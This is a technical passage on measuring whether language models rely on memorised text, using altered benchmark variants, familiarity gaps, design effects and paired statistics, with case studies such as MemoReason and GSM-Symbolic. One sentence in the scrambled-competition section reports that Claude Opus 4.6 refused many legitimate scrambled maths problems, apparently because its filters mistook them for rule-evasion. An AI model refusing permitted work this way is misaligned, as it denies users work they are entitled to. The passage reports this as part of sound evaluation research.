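A finished test produces two sets of marked answers, one for the originals and one for the variants. Suppose a model correctly answers 95 of 100 questions about real exemptions and 80 of 100 about altered ones. Of its 20 wrong answers about altered exemptions, 12 are the default answer. Four measures describe this result.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
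|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on variants | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Familiarity gap | 95% − 80% | 15 points |
| Error ratio | 20% / 5% | 4 |
| Default-answer rate | 12 / 20 | 60% |

The *error ratio* is the error rate on variants divided by the error rate on originals. The *default-answer rate* here is the share of wrong answers that match the default answer.

### Why no single measure is enough

Accuracy on variants depends on general ability as well as recall, and some answers may be right by accident. In the altered arithmetic of *MatheMagic*, the ordinary answer was still correct for about 20% of the questions; for example, 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4. When models had to infer the rule from 512 examples, excluding these questions lowered Qwen2.5-72B's score from 51.3% to 44.1%.

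The gap can be small because a model does badly on both the original and the altered texts. These four models took the *MemoReason* test by Tighidet and colleagues, which compares performance on real passages with performance on passages about invented people and places.

| Model | Real passages | Invented passages | Gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 3.37 points | 1.78 |
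| Gemma-4-26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 1.34 points | 1.11 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 5.31 points | 1.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.37 points | 1.06 |

Llama made three times as many errors as Claude on the invented passages, so it would be the worse choice for reading an unfamiliar contract, even though its gap and error ratio make it look more robust. The error ratio can also make a model that makes few errors on the originals look fragile, because a small loss of accuracy can multiply them.

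The default-answer rate depends on how many wrong answers are possible. If a question about an altered rule can only be answered "permitted" or "forbidden", every wrong verdict is the default answer, whatever caused it. Multiple choice has a milder form of this problem. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked models what a technician should inspect when sensor readings trigger an alert, then inverted the conditions. The leading model still chose the original answer 63% of the time. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so chance can't explain the result. Some of those choices may have been reasonable, though, because a faulty valve can make a room too hot or too cold.

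A default answer can also come from the prompt. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reverses mathematics problems by giving the original answer as a fact and asking for one of the original numbers. When a language model rewrote school problems in natural wording, 1.4% of all responses matched the original answer, compared with 5.7% when a script added the new question to the old text. The script often left the original question in place, so a model could have answered that one. Models could also have copied the original answer, which appeared in both versions. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence of memorization suggestive rather than conclusive.

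### Why ten variants are not ten independent questions

A model that misunderstands one template will probably get most of its variants wrong, so the tenth variant adds much less information than the first. Statisticians measure this with the within-template correlation, ρ, which is 0 when success on one variant doesn't help predict success on the others and 1 when the model solves either all of a template's variants or none.

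*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the effect for repeated answers, and the same algebra applies to variants. Suppose a template has *m* variants, each with probability *p* of a correct answer. If the answers were independent, the variance of the number correct would be *mp*(1 − *p*). Correlation adds a term for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of variants:

variance = *mp*(1 − *p*) + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*p*(1 − *p*) = *mp*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

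The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the total number of answers by it gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information.

Suppose a model answers 92% of 1,000 questions correctly, and the questions consist of 10 variants of each of 100 templates. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000) = 0.86 points and a 95% margin of 1.96 times that, or about 1.7 points. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,000 answers then carry only as much information as 1,000 / 5.5 ≈ 182 independent ones, and the margin grows to 3.9 points.

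Writing more templates helps much more than generating more variants, as the table shows for the same accuracy and correlation.

| Templates | Variants of each | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 | 3.8 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.7 points |

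The variants of a template can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent answers, however many there are. In this example, the limit is two. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports this limit for models that rated the same item repeatedly. In one set of tests, ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

The correlation of 0.5 is only an assumption, and a tester should estimate it from the results, because it can be much higher. De Silva and colleagues generated 6,690 questions from 118 maintenance rules and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 between answers to questions from the same rule. Their questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones, which widened the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5. The top three models scored within a point of one another, so the test could not separate them.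 Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, similarly found that the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages tripled once he allowed for questions sharing a passage.

### Comparing each original with its own variants

Some provisions are harder than others, in both their original and altered forms. A *paired comparison* removes much of this variation by comparing each original only with its own variants. For each template, the tester subtracts the average score on the variants from the score on the original. The average of these differences is the familiarity gap. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of templates.

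Miller gives a formula for how much pairing helps when comparing two models, and it works equally well for one model on two versions of a text. If *r* is the correlation between the original and variant scores,

*SE*<sub>gap</sub>² = *SE*<sub>original</sub>² + *SE*<sub>variant</sub>² − 2*r* × *SE*<sub>original</sub> × *SE*<sub>variant</sub>

If each score has a standard error of 2 points and the paired results have a correlation of *r* = 0.6, the standard error of the gap is 1.8 points. Ignoring the pairing would give 2.8 points.

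Even a paired test may need many templates. If the differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, 100 templates give a margin of error of 5.9 points, which is too wide to establish a 5-point gap. Under Miller's planning formula, an 80% chance of detecting that gap requires (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 5², or about 283 templates.

*Resampling by template* is another way to find the margin. The tester draws 100 templates at random from the 100 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn template comes with its original and all its variants. The tester calculates the gap, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Drawing individual answers instead would again wrongly treat variants of the same template as independent. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides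 free software that resamples whole groups in this way.

If each original has only one variant, *McNemar's test* is simpler. It uses only the pairs in which the model got one version right and the other wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 provisions, a model gets only the original right for 12 and only the variant right for 4. The gap is 8 points. If the two kinds of mismatch were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the gap could be due to chance.

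Standard margins of error fail when a model gets nearly everything right. For 100 correct answers out of 100, the textbook formula gives a margin of zero, and so does resampling, because there are no errors to draw. The *Wilson interval*, which corrects for this, runs from 96.3% to 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports simulations in which the textbook formula and basic resampling were the least accurate methods. The Wilson interval did better, although it needs an adjustment when answers come in groups.

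Testing many models also produces false alarms. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on a test of 14,042 questions. After correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons, he found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking could be due to chance. He had only overall scores, so he could not run a paired analysis, which might have separated more of the models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for analysing all the models together, but the method uses a single number for the similarity within groups, which may fit some templates badly.

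### What happened when familiar names and numbers disappeared

*MemoReason*, from September 2026, applies most of these methods to ordinary prose. Tighidet and colleagues wrote 12 questions about each of 100 passages. Some asked for a stated fact, and others required arithmetic, working with dates, or another kind of inference. Replacing the real details changed the correct answer for a third of the questions and left it the same for another third. The rest asked for something the passage didn't contain, so the model should have declined to answer.

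The researchers then made ten invented versions of every passage, producing 12,000 altered questions. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and marked the details to replace, and 15 people checked its work. Almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed human correction, which suggests that letting a model write variants unsupervised is risky.

All nine models did worse on the invented passages. The drop was larger than the overall gap on the questions that matter most, the reasoning questions whose answers changed. Each model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points on these, and resampling by passage showed that none of the losses was likely to be due to chance.

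The published error counts and drops in accuracy imply that Claude got 9 of the 300 original questions of this kind wrong, and 325 of their 3,000 variants. Its accuracy therefore fell from 97.0% to 89.2%, which gives an error ratio of 3.6, about twice the overall ratio of 1.78. But the ratio depends heavily on those 9 errors. With 12 errors on the originals it would be 2.7, and with 6 it would be 5.4.

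Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to these questions were default answers, depending on the model. For Claude, six or seven of its 325 errors were default answers. Correcting these would have raised its accuracy on the variants by about 0.2 points, a small part of its 7.8-point drop.

The averages also understate how many answers changed, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Claude got 5.5% of the variants wrong when it had answered the original correctly, and 2.1% of the originals wrong when it had answered the variant correctly. Seven of the nine models showed a clear imbalance like this in favour of the originals.

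On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, results ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models had a statistically significant loss. These smaller results need some caution because the researchers report 135 separate 95% intervals for different models and question types, and about seven would exclude zero by chance even if replacing the details had no effect.

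**Partial replacement.** An altered contract usually keeps most of the familiar wording, so it is more like a passage with some details replaced than one that is wholly invented. The researchers gave seven models passages with 10% to 90% of the details replaced. Six of the models were least accurate when 50% to 80% of the details were replaced, and their accuracy was 0.42 to 0.87 percentage points higher when every detail was replaced. Claude scored 91.88% with 80% replaced and 92.30% with everything replaced.

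Mixed passages could be harder because the remaining real names lead the model to recall facts that contradict the text. But the recoveries are small, and Tighidet and colleagues say they have not established whether they are statistically significant or what causes them.

**Reasoning effort.** More reasoning didn't close the gap. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B at three settings.

| Effort | Real passages | Invented passages | Gap | Error ratio |
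|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 points | 1.34 |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% | 4.35 points | 1.76 |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% | 4.36 points | 1.59 |

Medium effort gave the best accuracy on both kinds of passage, but a tester who looked only at the gap or the error ratio would choose low effort. The differences between the three gaps could be due to chance. OLMo-3-7B showed a similar pattern. The version trained to reason at length beat the ordinary version by 15.00 points on real passages, but by only 12.62 points on invented ones.

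These results don't contradict the finding by Ran and colleagues that reasoning reduced trap failures, because their traps ruled out the usual method, while the invented passages still allowed it.

### What a gap with few default answers can mean

Remembering the original text can help a model answer questions about it without causing a particular mistake on the variant. A reader who already knows the Apollo programme can keep its missions and dates straight more easily than those of an invented programme, and may notice when an answer looks wrong. Without that help, a model might make more ordinary slips on the variant, as a reader would, and its wrong answers would seldom match the original's answers.

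Memory can also interfere with one step of a calculation. Suppose a company was really founded in 1931 and merged in 1950, but the altered passage gives 1938 and 1949. Asked how many years separate the two events, a model that follows the passage answers 11, and one that repeats the real answer gives 19. A model that uses the real founding year from memory and the merger year from the passage answers 18. That error comes from memory, but the default-answer rate doesn't count it. The tester can catch such errors by calculating the mixed answers in advance.

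*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) provides slight evidence for this kind of interference. It scores how strongly each word in a model's reasoning seems to come from memorization. On unusual inputs, the score averaged 0.468 for wrong answers and 0.443 for correct ones. On ordinary inputs, correct answers scored higher, averaging 0.392 compared with 0.356 for wrong ones.

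Tighidet and colleagues looked for interference by keeping the real names and changing only numbers and dates. Real names should make the old facts easier to recall, but the reported default-answer rates for four models were only 1.95% to 3.22%. These low rates are weaker evidence against interference than they appear, because the researchers averaged the rates for each question and counted questions with no errors as zero. If a model made errors on only a fifth of the questions, a reported rate of 2.8% would mean an average of 14% on those questions.

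The gap might also come from invented names, such as "Velanthor" and "the Sovereign Pact Stability Council", rather than from memory. These names make the text less natural, and a model may confuse them more easily. But unnatural text should also lower scores on questions whose answers stay the same, and most models lost little there. Names also can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-35B lost 4.5 points on those questions when the researchers changed only numbers and dates. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, by contrast, lost 3.8 points when they changed only the names.

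Faulty answer keys could also produce the observed pattern. A mistake in a template's formula can make the expected answer wrong in the invented versions, mainly on questions whose answers change. The researchers reviewed the questions repeatedly, and in one check they found and fixed 15 faulty ones, about 1.4% of the set at the time. Undetected mistakes could still account for part of the drop, especially for a model as accurate as Claude.

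A recall audit would help decide between these explanations, but Tighidet and colleagues assumed that the models knew the passages because the topics were famous. They did check whether OLMo-3-7B-Think had a larger gap on passages whose names appeared more often in its training data, and found no clear relationship (correlation −0.10, 95% interval −0.25 to 0.03). This doesn't rule out memory, since frequency is only a rough guide to what a model remembers.

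### Telling stored answers, habit and difficulty apart

As with the convertible note, when both a number and the rule change, each cause of error produces a different wrong answer. For the debtor's $6,000 car, suppose the variant raises the limit from $4,450 to $5,200 and makes the protection all-or-nothing, so creditors can reach all $6,000. A model that repeats the stored answer gives $1,550, while one that applies the usual method to the new limit gives $800.

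| Result | Stored answers | Habitual method | Plain difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New limit, same rule | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls only if the sums are harder |
| New rule | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls if the rule is harder |
| Most common wrong answer when both change | $1,550 | $800 | No single figure |
| Same change to equally hard invented provisions | Smaller drop | Smaller drop, unless the habit carries over | Same drop |

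A tester who counts only $1,550 as the default answer would miss every error caused by habit, so it is worth reporting the two figures separately, along with the number of errors they are based on.

*MemoReason* can't test for habit in this sense, because the familiar method still worked on its invented passages. Its low default-answer rates are evidence that models weren't recalling stored answers, but they don't measure how often a model would apply the usual rule to a contract that changes it.

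*MatheMagic* changes the rules of arithmetic and sorts wrong answers into those that follow the ordinary rule and those that are wrong under both the ordinary rule and the new one. With few examples of the new rule, Qwen2.5-72B often gave the ordinary answer. With more examples, it gave fewer ordinary answers and made more unsuccessful attempts to apply the new rule. A drop in ordinary answers can therefore mean that a model has stopped defaulting to the old rule but still can't apply the new one.

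A further experiment separated the effect of familiar symbols from the difficulty of the task. One version gave familiar symbols such as + new meanings, and the other used letters for the same operations, as in "5 A 4". In both, the model had to work out the meanings from eight examples. Qwen2.5-72B scored 28.8% with the familiar symbols and 96.4% with the letters, so most of the difference must come from what the model already associated with the symbols. Qwen2.5 is an old model, but the comparison is easy to repeat with a newer one.

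## What altered mathematics benchmarks have shown

Researchers altered mathematics benchmarks early, because a program can check a numerical answer and the logic of a problem is easy to turn into code. Most of the work started from two collections, GSM8K and MATH. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. MATH contains harder problems, up to pre-calculus, in five levels of difficulty. Both had been public for years by 2024, so a high score could mean that a model had seen the answers.

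### Problems rewritten as code

In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, M B Srivastava and colleagues (2024) rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 MATH test problems as short programs. One of the original problems is to find the probability that the two E's in SIXTEEN are not next to each other after the letters are shuffled. For a word of *n* letters with two E's, the answer is (*n* − 2)/*n*, or 5/7 for SIXTEEN. The program can generate the same problem for random words of other lengths. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of its three variants.

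A problem counted as solved only if the model answered the original and all three variants correctly. GPT-4 answered 1,299 originals correctly (25.98%) but met this stricter standard on only 541 problems (10.82%). Srivastava and colleagues call the relative drop the "reasoning gap", which for GPT-4 is (25.98 − 10.82) / 25.98 = 58.35%. GPT-4 had the smallest gap of the models they tested, and the largest was 80.31%.

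Their scoring produces a gap even without memorization. Suppose a model remembers nothing and has an independent 50% chance of solving any version of a problem. It solves half the originals but solves both the original and one variant only a quarter of the time, which counts as a 50% relative gap. A model gets no credit for solving a variant after failing the original, so chance can only widen the gap. In practice, adding more variants after the first changed the gap little.

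However, 239 of the 541 problems that GPT-4 passed had nothing to vary, so their "variants" were copies of the original, which inflates the count. Of the other 1,060 problems it had originally solved, GPT-4 solved every variant of only 302, or 28%.

Some variants were also much harder than the originals. In one original, two spinners have only single-digit numbers, and the question is how often their product is a two-digit even number. GPT-4 answered "no solution" to all three variants, and Srivastava and colleagues concluded that its success on the original was spurious. But their program for generating variants could put five-digit numbers on the spinners and make the question about ten-digit products. It could also add extra numbers to a spinner that the text still described as having four sections, which would make "no solution" a sensible response.

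Srivastava and colleagues did not prompt the models to work step by step, and they expected the gaps to shrink with better prompting. Their results are reasonable evidence that 2023 models often failed when the numbers changed, but the size of the gaps is a poor measure of how much those models had memorized.

### Newly written school problems

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) used new problems instead of altering existing ones. They paid people to write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know what price would give a $24 profit. The set, GSM1k, is a large matched control for GSM8K.

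Zhang and colleagues took the most care to match the difficulty of GSM8K. A second group of people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of the 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed, a high failure rate for school arithmetic. The researchers later removed more problems so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K. The project cost about $180,000.

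Tests with people suggest that GSM8K and GSM1k are equally hard. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Another 19 people tried to spot the one new problem among five, and succeeded 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could solve unfamiliar problems. For example, Phi-2, a small model, lost 6% but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

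Leaked questions explain only part of these drops. Models that assigned higher probabilities to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. Mixtral-8x22b and its instruction-tuned version had the lowest and highest probabilities of all the models, yet their drops were similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems, or chosen among versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. Either practice could create a familiarity gap even if no test questions leaked into the training data.

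### GSM-Symbolic

In October 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, published GSM-Symbolic. They generated 50 variants from each of 100 templates and tested 25 models. They also made harder versions by adding clauses. In one problem, a call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A harder version lowers the price again after 25 minutes and takes 25% off bills over $10, which brings the cost to $18. Another set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause meant to have no effect on the answer.

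| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |

Most models did somewhat worse with new names and numbers, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not reason logically and were imitating steps from their training data. Drops of a few points are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially since GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points.

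The results with added clauses are weaker evidence still, because the extra clauses make the problems harder. A model that reasoned only from the text but made occasional mistakes would also do worse as the number of steps grew. The strongest model, o1-preview, did slightly better with two added clauses than with none.

Some of the published figures also look like copying errors. Llama3-8b scored 61% on the originals and its instruction-tuned version scored 74%, yet the results list both at 74.6% on the variants, with the same standard deviation. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version also share a variant score, 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The apparent 24-point loss for Gemma-7b is therefore best ignored.

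### Whether the smaller drops were real

Each model's score on the originals came from only 100 questions, so it had a wide margin of error. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts) makes this objection. For example, Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the originals, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 80% to 93%. Its average on the variants, 82.1%, is inside that range.

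Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether scores on the 50 sets of variants differed from the score on the originals, and found that most of the drops were statistically significant. But their test treats the original score as exact, so with enough variants almost any difference would be significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, though they doubt that extensive statistical testing adds much to their argument.

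The Wilson interval isn't ideal either, because it treats the originals and variants as unrelated questions. The variants come from the same 100 problems, so a paired comparison can detect smaller differences. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open-weight models, using a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty and resampling whole templates to account for clustering. They found a significant change for eight. Chance alone would produce about one in 20, so some models probably had a real gap.

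The other 12 showed no significant gap, but they may still have had one, because a test with 100 templates can easily miss a difference of five points.

The variants also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals. The answer to one original problem was 14 bouncy balls, but the template for its variants required between 85 and 200, so it could never generate the original.

Ivanova and colleagues estimated how much arithmetic errors contribute to the drop in accuracy by measuring how often two models made mistakes in addition. For Phi-3.5-mini, they predicted an 82.1% chance of getting all three sums right with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B, the predicted difference was only 0.8 points. The estimates come from a single template, so they show that arithmetic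 errors could explain a drop but don't establish that they explain most drops.

Długosz and colleagues measured the effect across the whole benchmark. They gave each question a score for the size of its numbers:

γ = Σ log<sub>10</sub>(*n*)

where *n* runs over the whole numbers written as digits in the question. The toy problem scores log<sub>10</sub>(31) + log<sub>10</sub>(8) + log<sub>10</sub>(9) + log<sub>10</sub>(62) = 5.14. A variant with 40 blocks, 30 animals, 20 rings and 200 toys scores 6.68. Allowing for γ removed half of the significant results that remained.

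The wording of the prompt mattered too. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the original prompt's eight worked examples in four ways, such as in plainer English or as Python code. For five of the eight affected models, the gap was no longer statistically significant with any of the four versions. A gap that depends on how the tester writes the examples is poor evidence that a model has memorized the questions. But the gaps may have shrunk only slightly, since a small change can make a result non-significant.

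*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* reports a more extreme case of a model struggling with changed numbers. The accuracy of OLMo 2 13B fell from 82.0% to 25.6% when GSM8K problems were rewritten with longer numbers, decimals or binary. The same changes lowered its accuracy almost as much, from 89.8% to 39.3%, when it only had to calculate the final formula. Most of the loss could therefore come from errors in calculation rather than in understanding the problem.

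### The irrelevant clauses

The drops on GSM-NoOp were far too large for these statistical objections to explain. In its best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

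Mirzadeh and colleagues thought that models subtract the kiwis because similar problems in their training data require subtraction. If so, the models are applying a familiar method rather than recalling a stored answer. Even eight worked examples of the same problem without the extra clause didn't help some of the stronger models.

But a sensible reader might also assume that a school problem mentions the small kiwis for a reason. That assumption is more reasonable in some of the published examples than in others. In one, a shopper buys supplies at stated current prices, and the problem adds that prices were 10% lower last year. The total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is clearly wrong. The model's mistake in another example is easier to excuse because the problem is oddly worded. Someone buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3 and plans to donate some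 of each, and the problem asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" them. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview counted only the items left after the donation and answered $39.

A replication in March 2026 tested how much such ambiguity matters. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the replicators had Claude Opus 4.6 write an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants, of which 945 were usable. GPT-4o's accuracy on these fell by almost the same amount as in 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also lost accuracy.

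They then asked GPT-5.5 to judge whether each clause was irrelevant, and it approved only 117 of the 945. For example, it approved a clause about a discount on orders larger than the one in the question. It rejected a clause that reclassified a basketball player's three-point shots as two-pointers, because that could change the answer. With the approved clauses, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero.

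The replicators used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the result for that model can't be due to two years of progress. The difference came from which clauses they kept. Many of the errors in their unaudited set were therefore probably reasonable readings of ambiguous questions.

The same explanation is less certain for Apple's original set. The new clauses produced a similar drop, but possibly for different reasons, and nobody outside Apple can check without the data. The kiwi and price examples show that at least some of the original errors were genuine.

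The audit also has weaknesses. With 117 questions and accuracy around 95%, the margin of error is about four points even before allowing for clustering, so the test could miss a small effect, though not a drop of 30 points. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a second auditor, approved 36% of the clauses, and the drops on that larger set were also indistinguishable from zero. But the two auditors often disagreed, with a kappa of only 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

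If the auditors are also language models, they may label as ambiguous the same clauses that models wrongly use. The audit would then remove the questions that models get wrong, and the drop in accuracy would disappear even if people found those questions clear. Human auditors could settle this by judging the clauses without seeing any model's answers.

### Edits that break the method

None of these benchmarks changed the governing rule, so a model could pass them by applying a familiar method. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates edits that leave the original method working from edits that make it fail. It makes both kinds of edit to problems from the hardest level of MATH, according to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025).

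Srivastava and colleagues quote an easier problem from MATH that can illustrate the difference. It asks which value of *x* minimizes *x*² − 14*x* + 3. A familiar shortcut is to halve the 14, which gives 7.

| Version | Correct answer | Halving the number before *x* |
|---|---|---|
| *x*² − 14*x* + 3 | 7 | 7 |
| *x*² − 10*x* + 3 | 5 | 5 |
| *x*³ − 14*x* + 3, for positive *x* | √(14/3) ≈ 2.16 | 7 |
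| *x*² − 14*x* + 3, for *x* no greater than 5 | 5 | 7 |

The same method still works after changing 14 to 10, but not after changing the square to a cube. The cubic problem normally requires calculus, so a model could fail because it can't do the mathematics. If *x* is instead limited to 5 or less, the method also no longer works, but the problem becomes only slightly harder. The expression keeps falling until *x* reaches 7, so its smallest value within the limit is at *x* = 5.

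*MATH-Perturb* acknowledges that its hard edits require more difficult problem-solving. A drop in scores on them therefore reflects both reliance on the familiar method and the extra difficulty, as it did for the altered Putnam problems that Hao and colleagues wrote. An edit like the limit on *x* is better for detecting habit, because the tester can predict the wrong answer that habit would produce and the model needs few new skills to avoid it.

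*MATH-Perturb* predicted that edits of this sort might soon become the main obstacle to using models in the real world. The later physics tests by Ran and colleagues support that prediction only modestly, because the strongest models seldom made the errors the tests were designed to provoke.

### Scrambled competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, from April 2026, by contrast, leaves the mathematics of AIME problems unchanged and alters only how the text appears. Some of its 13 alterations reverse the letters of each word, mix two problems together, or write the text back and forth across a grid. Others insert "not not" before a word or define a word to mean its opposite. When a change needs decoding, the prompt explains how to reverse it.

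GPT-5.4's score fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while some open-weight models scored zero on particular alterations. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules, but they didn't test this.

The largest losses came from scrambling letters and layouts, while all the models did fairly well with altered words. When the text ran back and forth across the rows of a grid, Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems and Qwen3-30B scored 16%. When it ran up and down the columns, Gemini scored 65% and Qwen3-30B about 1%. Both layouts contain the same problem, so the difference in scores must come from decoding the text or from the effort that decoding takes.

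These scores are weak evidence for or against recall. A model that failed to decode a problem could not go on to solve it, and a model that decoded it could still have remembered the answer, because the 2024 and 2025 problems were public. The results do show that the best models of early 2026 no longer depended on a problem's usual appearance.

When the researchers also put several unrelated problems in one prompt, all five open-weight models did worse on the last problem than when it appeared alone. Testing an original and its variants in the same prompt could therefore produce a gap in scores that is not caused by familiarity.

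### What AI proofs add

Since these benchmarks appeared, AI models have begun to solve problems that no one had solved. For example, an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in May 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported.

A model can't retrieve a solution that doesn't exist yet, so the result is much stronger evidence than any score on school problems could be against the general claim that language models only repeat their training data. It also means that the broad conclusion Mirzadeh and colleagues drew in 2024 is untenable for the best current models. A new proof may still combine methods the model learned in training, just as human proofs combine known methods.

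But finding a proof is a different task from detecting a change to a familiar text. An open problem has no default answer for the model to repeat. If a model proves the usual version of a theorem instead of the altered version it was given, proof-checking software can reject the proof, and the model can try again. Someone who asks a model about an altered convertible note usually has no such check. The model can answer 580,000 shares, the figure under the customary terms, and the arithmetic will be correct even though the price is wrong.

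A better mathematical test of this skill would change one condition in each of several well-known theorems so that the usual conclusion fails, then ask the model whether the conclusion still holds. For example, every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, including both endpoints, has a maximum. If the interval excludes the endpoints, the function *f*(*x*) = *x* has no maximum, because its values get closer to 1 without reaching it. This example is common in textbooks, so a good test would need less familiar changes. It would also need some changes that leave the conclusion true, or a model could pass by always answering that the conclusion fails.

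## Financial contracts and company data

Tests of AI models in finance often mix calculating what a contract pays with forecasting a price, a return or a credit rating. Only the calculation has an exact answer once the terms and facts are known. If a tester deletes the final interest payment from a bond, they can calculate its new value at a given rate and check the model's answer against it. But if they cut a company's reported profit by a fifth, nobody knows what its share price would have done, so the test shows only whether the model's forecast changes.

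### Templates for financial calculations

*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) contains 290 templates for financial problems, five for each of 58 topics. Each one prints a worked solution as well as the answer. In one of the easier templates, an investor puts money into an account that compounds interest quarterly. The program calculates the final balance and subtracts the original deposit. A harder template adds a second deposit partway through, so the two sums earn interest for different lengths of time. Language models drafted the templates, and finance experts found faults in 29 of them, including five with the wrong formula.

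The benchmark checks a model's steps as well as its answer. Software pairs the model's steps with the program's and credits a pair only if the wording is similar and the results agree to within 5%. In a recall test, this could help show where a model stopped following the text. But the combined scores barely separate strong models. Eleven of the 13 leading models scored between 65 and 67 out of 100, and GPT-5-mini scored highest even though ten of the others got more final answers right.

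The final answers are easier to interpret. GPT-4.1 got 84.7% of 2,900 problems right, GPT-5 82.0%, and Fin-R1, a small model trained for finance, 52.8%. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were less accurate on the advanced problems, which need about four steps, than on the basic ones, which need about two. Accuracy fell more steeply for the small open models. DeepSeek-R1 got 29.0% right, compared with 84.3% for the later DeepSeek-V3.1. R1 reasons at length, so the limit of 4,096 tokens per response may have cut off many of its answers.

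None of these scores measures recall. The templates change only surface details and values, and Xie and colleagues did not compare familiar rules with altered ones.

A tester could reuse the templates with altered rules, but would have to tighten the 5% tolerance. Suppose the original account compounds interest quarterly and the altered one pays simple interest. On $5,000 at 4% for one year, the correct interest changes from $203.02 to $200. A model that still compounds quarterly is off by only 1.5%, so the software would mark its answer as correct. At 8% for ten years, the interest is $6,040 under the original rule and $4,000 under the altered one, so even a 5% tolerance would catch the error.

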